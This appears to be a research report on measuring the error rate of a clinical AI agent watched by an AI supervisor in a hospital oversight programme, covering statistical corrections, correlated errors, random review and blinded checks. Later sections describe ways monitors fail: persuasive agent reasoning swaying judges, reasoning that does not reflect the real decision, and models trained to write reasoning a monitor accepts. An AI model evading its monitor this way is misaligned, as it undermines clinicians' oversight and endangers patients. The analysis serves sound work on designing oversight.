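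The simplest measure of the agent's error rate is the flag rate, the share of actions that the supervisor flags, but it can be badly wrong. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and gave a correction that also works for an agent's errors.

### Correcting the flag rate

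The correction needs two facts about the supervisor: its sensitivity, the share of wrong actions that it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct actions that it passes. Suppose that both are 95 percent and that 3 percent of the agent's actions are seriously wrong. As in the earlier example, the supervisor then flags 7.7 percent of actions, more than twice the true error rate. Rogan and Gladen's correction is

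true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.077 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.027 ÷ 0.90, or 3 percent.

The numerator subtracts the 5 percent of actions that the supervisor would flag even if the agent never erred. The denominator rescales the remainder, because the flag rate would rise by only 90 percentage points, from 5 to 95 percent, if the agent went from never erring to always erring. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the supervisor flags wrong actions more often than correct ones. If the supervisor flags actions at random, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

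In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate the grading model's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that both people and the model have judged.

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the agent's true error rate is 3 percent and the hospital enters 95 percent for a sensitivity that is really 90, the estimate drops only to 2.8 percent. If it instead enters 95 percent for a specificity that is really 96, the estimate drops to 1.9 percent, more than a third below the true rate. Measuring specificity to within half a point requires reviewing about 7,300 correct actions, which takes roughly 600 hours at five minutes each.

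Small calibration sets can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items were really in a catalogue. For a set of films, the researchers had only three labelled examples of items outside the catalogue, and three of their four corrected rates were below zero.

### What correlated errors do to the estimate

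Even a perfectly measured sensitivity and specificity give the wrong answer if they come from cases where the two systems' errors were independent and the hospital applies them where the errors are correlated. If the agent errs on a share *p* of cases and the supervisor on a share *q*,

flag rate = *p* + *q* − 2 × P(both err)

The supervisor flags every error of the agent's that it does not share, and it raises a false alarm whenever it errs alone. With *p* and *q* fixed, each additional shared error therefore removes two flags. The joint-error formula gives these results when the true error rate is 3 percent and the supervisor errs on 5 percent of cases:

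| Correlation *r* | Flag rate | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 4.7% | below zero | 3% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the hospital would conclude that its agent makes fewer than half as many serious errors as it really does. In this example, the supervisor's actual sensitivity is 70 percent and its specificity is 95.8 percent. Using those figures would give the correct error rate, but nobody can measure them without reference judgements on this agent's own actions.

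The size of the bias depends on how the agent's and the supervisor's errors overlap. If a common cause hides a fifth of the agent's errors from the supervisor but leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, the estimate is about 2.4 percent. That is closer to the truth, even though the supervisor misses those errors.

Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers measured sensitivity at 87.1 percent and specificity at 96.8 percent on 164 labelled pairs, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming both rates stayed constant. Whenever fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs were judged similar, they set the corrected rate to zero. This convention is reasonable when the true rate is near zero, but in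 a hospital it would make the agent in the bottom row of the table appear on a dashboard as one that never makes serious errors.

A low flag rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions for real customers. The checker caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true error rate from a flag rate of zero, so the paper concludes that only separate human data can put a limit on that rate. With such a weak checker, a flag rate of 10 percent could mean that 29 to 56 percent of the work was defective. This range is only illustrative, because the paper measured how well the checker caught patterns of failure, while the correction requires its performance on single turns of conversation.

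### A supervisor certified on one agent and used on another

A supervisor's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the agent it watches. Suppose that evaluators certify a supervisor at 95 percent on both measures with agent A, whose errors are independent of the supervisor's. A hospital then uses these figures to compare agent A with agent B, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the supervisor's. Agent A errs on 3 percent of its actions and agent B on 4 percent, but the supervisor flags 7.7 percent of A's actions and 6.9 percent of B's. Correcting the flag rates with the certified sensitivity and specificity gives estimated error rates of 3.0 percent for A and 2.1 percent for B, so the hospital would buy B, even though B errs more often.

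A software update could cause the same problem without a change of supplier. If agent A's developers moved it to the supervisor's foundation model and its actual error rate rose from 3 to 4 percent, the hospital's records would show an improvement.

Lee and colleagues showed that a calibration remains valid on new cases if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. Language models probably don't meet this condition as judges, since Goel and colleagues found that they were more lenient towards models whose mistakes resembled their own.

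Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers reuse a calibration and the condition fails. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, marked exam answers written by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler scored each judge by *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when marking Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 scored 0.53 and 0.18 respectively. The fact that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 share a developer can't be the main explanation for the lower scores on Gemma 3's answers, because Mistral Large's score also dropped.

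Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind. Applying one calibration to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 3 between 22 and 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that clearly excluded the true difference. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judges treated them more evenly, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points.

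The bias is proportional to 1/*J*. A supervisor with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity has a *J* of 0.9, so it would amplify a mismatch far less than Fiedler's judges did in biology. But serious clinical errors are much rarer than wrong exam answers, and even a small bias can reverse the ranking of two agents that err on 3 and 4 percent of their actions.

ADVOCATE has one supervisor for three clinical agents, but it may not be equally strict with each, so its verdicts may not support a fair comparison between them. OpenAI works with both Stanford and Updoc. If that connection made the supervisor's errors overlap more with Updoc's than with Atman's or Tempus's, Updoc's agent would receive fewer flags for the same number of mistakes. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model before comparing them. ARPA-H could require the same for each agent, and a new check after each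 major update. An FDA qualification based on tests with one agent would not show whether the supervisor is equally strict with others.

### Two imperfect tests and no reference

Medical statisticians have long had to evaluate tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a way to do this without a reference standard, in which doctors apply two tests to the same people in two populations with different rates of the disease.

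The method works because there are as many independent facts as unknowns. In each population, people fall into four groups: positive on both tests, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. The four shares must add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent facts, for a total of six. The six unknowns are the false positive and false negative rates of each test and the prevalence of the disease in each population. The calculation assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among people who have the disease, an error on one test does not change the chance of an error on the other, and likewise among people who do not have it.

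Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine 3.1 percent. These estimates of missed cases were close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent found in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

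A hospital could use the method for a yes-or-no question that both AI systems answer, such as whether raising a patient's spironolactone would be unsafe. The supervisor would have to record its answer before seeing the agent's. The two populations might be a kidney clinic, where an increase is often unsafe, and a general clinic, where it rarely is. The hospital could then estimate both systems' error rates from their answers alone, with no clinical review.

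Conditional independence is the weak assumption. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example barely meets this condition, since both tests look for a skin reaction on the arm. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why the assumption fails. Tests may work in a similar way, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood, or they may all be more sensitive when the disease is severe. For the clinical agent and its supervisor, the close equivalents are a shared foundation model and cases that are hard for any system.

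When errors overlap, the method treats the agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that each system misses 10 percent of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and that their errors correlate at 0.2 within each group. Even with unlimited data, Hui and Walter's method would estimate these error rates at 7.9 and 3.9 percent, about a fifth too low. More records would make the hospital more confident in the wrong figures. In the extreme case, two copies of one system that always gave the same answer would appear to make no errors.

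A third test that errs independently can look less accurate than it is. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated four related blood tests and one independent laboratory culture, with 500 patients in each simulated study. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients and the analysis ignored this, it underestimated the culture's specificity. The 95 percent interval contained the true value in only about 8 percent of the simulations. When only the culture detected an infection, the analysis tended to count it as a false positive.

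A hospital pharmacists' drug-interaction table could be misjudged in the same way as the culture. If the clinical agent and the supervisor both overlook the danger of combining trimethoprim with spironolactone, the table's correct warnings would look like false alarms, and the hospital might switch them off.

Statisticians disagree about how much the independence assumption matters in practice. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring moderate dependence generally causes little bias. Torrance-Rynard and Walter, in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance*, also found that the bias was often small, but noted a possible exception in screening for rare diseases with tests of low specificity. Supervising an agent that errs on 3 percent of its actions resembles such screening, because false alarms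 outnumber caught errors even at a specificity of 95 percent. Keddie and colleagues add that wrongly assuming independence is much less harmful than wrongly treating one of the tests as perfect.

Better models allow for dependence, but they need more data than two systems can supply. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) note in *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* that classical methods require results from at least four tests. They instead use a Bayesian analysis, which makes up for the missing information with prior assumptions about the tests. For a clinical agent and its supervisor, the analyst would have to make assumptions about the same dependence that the hospital wanted to measure.

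### Reviewing a random sample

A hospital can check the agent's work without relying on the supervisor's verdicts. If clinicians review a random sample of the agent's actions, including ones the supervisor passed, the share they find wrong is an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate by the clinicians' standard. Correlation between the two AI systems doesn't affect this estimate.

The supervisor can still make the estimate more precise. In prediction-powered inference, statisticians combine a large set of machine verdicts with a small set of human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write a weighted version of it, known as PPI++, in a form equivalent to

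estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all other actions − flag rate in the sample)

where λ is a weight. Suppose that clinicians review 3,000 random actions and find 84 serious errors, or 2.8 percent. The supervisor flagged 7.2 percent of the sample but 7.7 percent of everything else, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few errors. With λ at 0.37, the estimate rises by 0.37 × 0.5 points, to about 3.0 percent.

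If the supervisor misses a whole class of errors, it misses them both inside and outside the sample, so the term in brackets still averages zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance. The original, unweighted form of prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1.

How much the supervisor helps depends on the weight and the correlation. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the running example, assuming that unreviewed actions far outnumber reviewed ones. The baseline, reviewing the sample and ignoring the supervisor, is set to 100, and lower is better.

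| Method | Variance, independent errors | Variance, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' sample alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction, calibrated on that sample | 202 | 360 |
| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 164 | 168 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 67 | 78 |

Two of the methods are worse than ignoring the supervisor, because at this error rate its false alarms add more noise than its catches remove. With the best weight, the supervisor cuts the variance by 33 percent if its errors are independent of the agent's and by 22 percent if they correlate at 0.2. To estimate the agent's error rate to within half a percentage point, clinicians would need to review about 4,470 actions without the supervisor, 3,500 with a correlated supervisor and 2,990 with an independent one. At five minutes per action, an independent supervisor saves clinicians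 about 43 more hours than a correlated one.

On this measure, separation is useful but not decisive. It matters much more if the hospital also uses clinicians' existing reviews. Clinicians already check every escalated action, so the hospital needs a random sample only of the actions that passed. If the errors are independent, one passed action in 615 is wrong, and the variance for a given sample size falls to about 5 on the table's scale. At a correlation of 0.2, one in 105 is wrong and the variance is 29, so the hospital must review about six times as many passed actions for the same precision.

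Clinicians who review a random sample of the agent's actions also make mistakes, and when the agent's errors are rare, a few reviewer mistakes can distort the estimated error rate. If reviewers misjudge 2 percent of actions at random, they will report an error rate of 4.9 percent for an agent whose true rate is 3 percent. Hui and Walter likewise warned in 1980 that treating a physician's diagnosis as correct inflates the apparent errors of a computer. If reviewers accept the same false laboratory value as the agent, the estimate will be too low. Having a second clinician review every apparent error would remove many of the random mistakes, but not the mistakes that reviewers share with the agent.

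Reviewers also need to work without seeing the supervisor's verdict. The form people filled in for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. If reviewers tend to accept a "safe" verdict, they will miss some of the errors the sample is meant to reveal.

Each clinical agent, and each major version of it, needs its own calibration sample. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference with a calibration borrowed from another model becomes Rogan and Gladen's correction and has the same problems. Even with separate samples, the method was inaccurate on his biology questions. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value. A hospital usually has only one sample, and even an unbiased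 method can be far off on a single sample because it is right only on average over many.

### Testing the supervisor

One way to measure the supervisor's catch rate, which some estimates rely on, is to plant errors. Evaluators take cases in which the agent acted correctly, change one detail, and see whether the supervisor flags the error. They might multiply a dose by ten, replace last week's potassium result with one from April, or add a stomach bug to the phone transcript. They know the right verdict because they made the error. If they also include the unaltered version of each case, a supervisor that flags everything will score badly.

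However, a planted-error test mostly measures how well the supervisor catches errors from causes that it and the agent do not share. If a hospital uses that figure in the correction, the resulting estimate will be misleading.

Evaluators can learn more by comparing how often the supervisor catches planted errors with how often it catches the agent's own. If it catches 190 of 200 planted errors but only 70 of 100 that the agent made on its own, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The supervisor and the agent may make mistakes for the same reasons, or the agent's own errors may be harder to detect, since one capable system has already failed to avoid them. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators could give the supervisor errors from each of ADVOCATE's three clinical agents, matched for difficulty using cardiologists' ratings, and check whether it misses one agent's errors unusually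 often.

In describing its outside studies, ARPA-H mentions edge cases, which are unusual situations that push a system to its limits, but not planted errors. The first study, on synthetic data and simulated patients, starts at month 9, and the second starts at month 21. If the programme's timeline began with the awards, those months are June 2027 and June 2028. The second study may use actual or simulated patients, each with a health record. Teams may use the Johns Hopkins laboratory's data in their applications to the FDA.

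Testing on synthetic patients harms nobody, and it lets evaluators create as many rare combinations as they like and give all three agents the same patients. The risk is that the synthetic records may be medically wrong. If a language model writes them and leaves out trimethoprim's effect of raising potassium, its synthetic patients will take the drug with spironolactone and stay well. The agent and the supervisor will then appear to have been right to allow it. Pharmacists could reduce this risk by writing some of the cases, and evaluators could base others on past patients whose outcomes are known.

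A supervisor that catches 80 percent of errors in a set of edge cases chosen for their difficulty may catch far more, or somewhat fewer, in ordinary practice. Sensitivity and specificity vary with the mix of cases, so evaluators can't use figures from such a set in Rogan and Gladen's correction. They need a second set that reflects the patients the agent will treat.

That second set has to be fairly large. An agent at its Phase 1A limit makes serious errors in 5 percent of its actions, so reviewers must check about 2,000 actions to find 100 errors, or 6,000 actions for all three agents. With two reviewers per action at five minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours, or about three full-time clinicians for the two months that each study lasts. This is affordable in a programme of $62.7 million. But ARPA-H warns that a late study for any one team could delay the whole programme, so the laboratory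 will have little time to enlarge a study if its results are unclear.

The laboratory will also find it hard to interpret the results from Stanford's supervisor, because the programme has no other supervisor to compare it with. If it catches 70 percent of an agent's errors, it might be weak, or the errors might have been very hard to spot. Testing a second supervisor on the same cases would help to settle the question. The laboratory could build a simple one, for testing only, from an existing language model and a drug-interaction table. If the simple one caught 85 percent, that would suggest that Stanford's is weak. Bidders for the supervisor had to include a plan for clinical validation, but a team's own validation does not replace this comparison.

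### Held actions leave no outcome

Outcomes may offer a better standard than clinicians' opinions, but only when the agent's action is carried out. If the agent raises a patient's dose and her potassium is normal a week later, the increase probably did no harm. But when the supervisor holds the increase and a clinician cancels it, nobody learns what the higher dose would have done. Correct and overcautious holds look the same in the record, because either way the patient stays on the old dose and nothing dramatic happens.

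Walter describes a related problem with screening in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*. Usually only people with a positive result go on to have a confirming test, so the cases that the test missed stay hidden. With a supervised agent, information is missing for both flagged and passed actions. Clinicians give verdicts only on flagged actions, which often have no outcome, so passed actions can be judged only by their outcomes. A hospital that compared the two groups would be judging them by different standards.

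The missing outcomes also affect learning, because ARPA-H wants clinicians' feedback to improve both agents. If clinicians mistakenly uphold a false alarm, their feedback trains the supervisor to raise it again, and no outcome ever reveals the mistake. Undertreatment, already the usual failing in heart failure care, could persist this way without appearing in the safety statistics.

Running the supervisor silently, so that it records verdicts but nobody acts on them, would fill part of the gap. This could begin in the shadow-mode deployments that ARPA-H expects at Kaiser Permanente. But patients' outcomes would then depend on what the clinician did, so they would be evidence about the agent only when it chose the same action as the clinician.

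A hospital could go further and let the agent propose real prescriptions while a clinician signs each one, with the supervisor's verdict hidden from both. Clinicians would then approve some prescriptions that the supervisor had flagged, and the outcomes would show whether the flags were justified. The hospital can only do this at the start, while clinicians still approve every prescription. Once most prescriptions go ahead without a clinician's approval, hiding the flags would remove the patients' main protection.

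Randomised holds can continue afterwards. The hospital holds a small random share of the actions the supervisor passed until clinicians have reviewed them. It mixes these with the flagged actions so that reviewers can't tell them apart. With 10,000 actions a week, holding 1 percent of the passed actions adds about 8 hours of review to the usual 64. Over a year, reviewers would find about 8 missed errors if the two systems' errors were independent and about 46 if they correlated at 0.2. The same reviews supply the random sample for prediction-powered inference, and they let clinicians stop wrong actions before they reach patients.

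To learn what would have happened if a held action had gone ahead, the hospital has to run the opposite experiment and release some flagged actions at random. This would be reckless for a tenfold overdose but is easier to defend for borderline cases. If the hospital has set the supervisor's escalation threshold correctly, holding an action at that threshold has the same expected harm as letting it through, so choosing at random should leave patients no worse off on average. An ethics committee would still have to agree, and patients would have to consent. The study would also need about 760 borderline patients in each group to detect, with reasonable reliability, a rise in dangerous potassium levels from 1 to 3 percent of patients.

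## How much of the clinical agent's reasoning the supervisor should see

Clinicians who review a sample of the agent's actions give more trustworthy verdicts if they don't know what the supervisor decided. Designers face a similar choice about whether to show the supervisor the agent's reasoning. The proposal to raise the woman's spironolactone may come with a written argument: her potassium is normal at 4.4, her blood pressure allows a higher dose, she still has symptoms, and guidelines support 25 mg. A supervisor that reads this argument knows which potassium value to look up and could find that it dates from April. But it may also agree without checking, because every step sounds reasonable. Without the argument, the supervisor has to search the record itself, which takes longer but keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing its verdict.

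Under ADVOCATE's plan, the supervisor would see much of the clinical agent's reasoning. ARPA-H wants the teams to write an open-source protocol that tracks this reasoning across whole conversations with patients and carries the remote control link. The supervisor needs to read some of the reasoning to judge its uncertainty and notice if it gets worse. But ARPA-H also wants to minimise sycophancy, and separate training will help less if the supervisor sees the agent's argument with every case. The description of the protocol leaves open whether the supervisor should form its own view before seeing the agent's reasoning.

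### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this should be 5 mg", and the second nurse looks for 5 mg.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required independent checks for most medicines and had a flow chart showing how to do them. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, 3,296 got a primed one and only 36 got an independent one. Errors were about as common with a double check as without, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses, on a broad definition that included departures from hospital policy. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95 percent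 interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. The checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day.

Where double checks were optional, doses that got one had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Nurses chose when to ask for those checks, perhaps when they were already unsure, so the benefit may not come from the second check alone. The Sydney figures are good evidence that routine primed checks achieve little, but they include too few independent checks to show whether those work.

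Earlier research doesn't settle the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review led by Alain Koyama, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should continue to use independent checks judiciously.

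A randomised trial published in 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independence directly. Eighty-two nurses gave medicines in simulations that contained planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7 percent. If two nurses each caught 66.3 percent and their misses were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.337², or 88.6 percent. The pairs achieved about half of that gain over single checking.

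Part of the shortfall came from social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double checks did not significantly improve their results, while experienced nurses improved from 63.2 to 82.5 percent. A language model has no obvious equivalent of loafing, but the agent's developers may test it less thoroughly if they expect a supervisor to catch its mistakes.

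A busy nurse on the Sydney wards could hardly avoid mentioning the dose to a colleague, but a hospital can program its software to withhold the agent's answer from the supervisor every time.

### Two readers of one mammogram

Breast screening provides much larger numbers. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, which is called blinding.

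*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records from 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. At women's first screenings, second readers recalled 74.7 percent of the women the first reader had recalled when they could see that decision, and 69.8 percent when they could not. They recalled 2.3 percent of the remaining women either way. Second readers seem to have been influenced by a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision not to recall her.

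Blinding the second reader made no clear difference to how many cancers the English centres found. Centres that used blinding had slightly fewer false alarms, and 22.1 percent of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent elsewhere. But first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, which blinding the second reader can't explain, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

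A Dutch study with a stronger design, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, alternated between the two methods every month, over 87,487 mammograms. Screening detected 83 percent of cancers in the blinded months and 76 percent in the non-blinded months. For every 1,000 women, blinded reading led to about 0.9 more cancer detections and 4.4 more recalls.

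The two countries handled disagreements differently, which may explain the contrast. English centres sent them to a third reader or a group, a step called arbitration, whereas Cooper and colleagues describe the Dutch study as having no arbitration. A second opinion is useful mainly when it differs from the first, and then someone has to choose between them. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a later Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms, the second reader found 82 more cancers but added 612 recalls, 530 of which found no cancer. A blinded supervisor will also produce disagreements that turn out to be harmless, so the hospital needs an easy way to resolve them.

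### Model judges and persuasive explanations

Language models that judge other models' answers may be easier to sway than radiologists. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge the same answers with and without seeing the reasoning that led to them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered only 23 percent of one set of factual questions correctly. The table converts four judges' results on that set into shares of the wrong and the correct answers.

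| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted most answers once it had an explanation. DeepSeek and Claude used the same explanations to find mistakes, but they also rejected many more correct answers. In a hospital where 97 percent of the agent's actions are correct, an increase in wrong rejections like Claude's would overwhelm clinicians with false alarms.

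A set of school mathematics problems resembles clinical supervision more closely in that errors were rare. Qwen3-8B got 94 percent of the problems right, leaving about 30 wrong answers out of 500. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted 12 of the 30 after seeing only the answers and 26 after also seeing the reasoning. Its share of correct verdicts still rose from 75 to 95 percent, because it accepted nearly every answer and most were right. A supervisor that changed in this way would appear to improve on ARPA-H's accuracy measure while missing more than twice as many errors. None of the ten judges caught more wrong answers in this set after reading the reasoning, although 30 wrong answers are too few to rank the judges.

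The judges also responded partly to how smoothly the argument read. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. All ten judges are older than the models ADVOCATE's teams can use. Newer supervisors should be harder to fool, but newer clinical agents will also write better arguments, so the gap in ability between the two probably matters more than the supervisor's ability alone.

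Deliberate persuasion can also sway AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judges tested were susceptible to persuasive wording and often gave inflated marks to wrong mathematical solutions. A clinical agent could have the same effect on its supervisor without trying to, because an agent trained to reassure patients and explain decisions clearly may write in the same style when it is wrong.

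The medical evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, reports that model judges often mistake surface features for quality. One automated examiner in medical education marked leniently until its users told it to be stricter. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a clinician's opinion can make a medical model's recommendations better or worse, so deference sometimes helps. *ROUNDS* (2026) examines whether models abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one attributed to a clinician. The study used GPT-5-mini to match free-text diagnoses to the answer options. The model rarely overlooked a valid match, but it accepted too many wrong matches. Two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7 percent of those it accepted.

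Reading the agent's argument also draws the supervisor's attention to what the argument contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges of clinical notes tend to miss omissions. It also distinguishes endorsement, in which a clinician sees the machine's verdict and does not object, from measurement, in which the clinician judges the item without seeing that verdict. By this standard, a supervisor that starts from the agent's reasoning can only endorse the agent's conclusion.

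### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Even a supervisor that cannot be swayed by the agent's reasoning may learn less from it than expected, because the steps a language model writes are not guaranteed to be the ones that determined its answer. The agent might propose 25 mg because that dose usually comes next in its training records, then justify it with a paragraph about potassium. The supervisor could verify every sentence of that paragraph without finding out why the agent chose the dose. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning may make this worse by teaching the model to write reasoning that the monitor accepts.

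ADVOCATE's clinical agents will differ in how reliably their accounts reflect their reasoning. The log of Atman's rule engine accurately records how it got from the potassium value to the dose, but it doesn't show why a language model gave the engine a value from April. A supervisor that trusted the whole account equally would rely too much on the language model's part, which is the least dependable.

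*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) offers some support for showing the supervisor more than the agent's answers. The researchers manipulated medical models, in one task to make them leave out a pathology, and compared how well this could be detected from the answers and from a verbalised account of the model's internal state. Two physicians reviewed 234 answers from Gemma-3 and flagged almost none of those with the omission. An automated judge reading the answers did no better. The verbalised account was the most sensitive source throughout, though its advantage was sometimes small. In a task with images and a covertly promoted drug, it exposed 95 and 79 percent of the manipulated cases, depending on the method of manipulation, compared with 87 and 74 percent for physicians reading the answers, but these differences were not statistically significant.

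The result supports having the supervisor examine more than the agent's answer. It is weaker evidence about explanations the agent writes for its supervisor, because these differ from an account of the model's internal state. To copy the method, Stanford would need access to the internals of another company's model, and a company that rents its model from someone else may be unable to provide that.

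For now, the agent's written reasoning is more useful for finding possible errors than as evidence of safety. For example, if the agent writes that a patient's potassium was normal "last week", the supervisor can check the date of the test and will have found a real fault if it is wrong. But even if every statement is correct, the supervisor has learned only that the written reasoning contains no visible mistake.

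### A staged check of the spironolactone dose

A staged design could keep most of the benefit of both approaches. The supervisor first decides from the record alone, then compares its decision with the agent's, and reads the agent's reasoning only if the two decisions differ.

In the woman's case, the first stage gives the supervisor her laboratory results, diagnoses, prescriptions and what she said on the phone. The supervisor must decide whether to raise, lower or keep the dose of each of her heart failure drugs, or wait for a test. This wording is neutral, whereas "Is 25 mg of spironolactone safe?" would reveal the agent's proposal. The supervisor finds that her last potassium and kidney results are from April and that she had a stomach bug last week. It records "wait for a test", along with the entries it relied on, and can't edit that verdict later.

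The hospital's software then compares the two decisions. The agent recommends raising the dose and the supervisor recommends a test, so the prescription goes on hold. The software should also compare the evidence behind each decision. If both systems had recommended raising the dose, but one had relied on April's potassium result and the other on a result from Monday, their agreement would be partly coincidental.

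In the third stage, the supervisor reads the agent's argument and looks for a fact that the supervisor itself missed. It may withdraw its objection only by citing an entry in the record that answers the objection, such as a recent potassium result in a scanned letter from another hospital. The agent's confidence doesn't count, and neither does a general argument that the increase is routine. Here, the agent cites the April result, which the supervisor has already seen, so the objection stands and the woman gets a blood test.

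Researchers have already used parts of this design in cardiology. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checks claims against European heart guidelines. A second model, GPT-5.4, judged 300 claims that the first checker had accepted, and disagreed on 11. A clinical expert then reviewed all 11 disagreements and a random 89 of the other 289 without seeing either model's verdict. Concentrating on disagreements saved work, and the random sample could catch errors that both models had missed. But GPT-5.4 received the same retrieved passages as the first checker, so if the search missed the relevant guideline, both would have judged the claim without it.

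The third stage carries the main risk because it reintroduces the agent's persuasive argument. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and 300 are errors. The blind first stage disagrees with 285 of the errors and with 970 of the 9,700 correct actions, since several treatments may be acceptable. The third stage then clears 80 percent of the disagreements over correct actions. It may also clear some of the 285 errors, and how many depends on how often a bad argument succeeds.

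| Design | Missed errors | False alarms | Clinicians' review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every disagreement goes to a clinician | 15 | 970 | 105 hours |
| Staged, bad arguments succeed 4% of the time | 26 | 194 | 39 hours |
| Staged, bad arguments succeed 20% of the time | 72 | 194 | 35 hours |

Evaluators can measure this success rate before deployment by giving the supervisor wrong proposals that it has already rejected, attaching a well-written argument to each, and counting how often it changes its verdict. If the rate is high for some type of action, the hospital can send disagreements about that type of action directly to a clinician.

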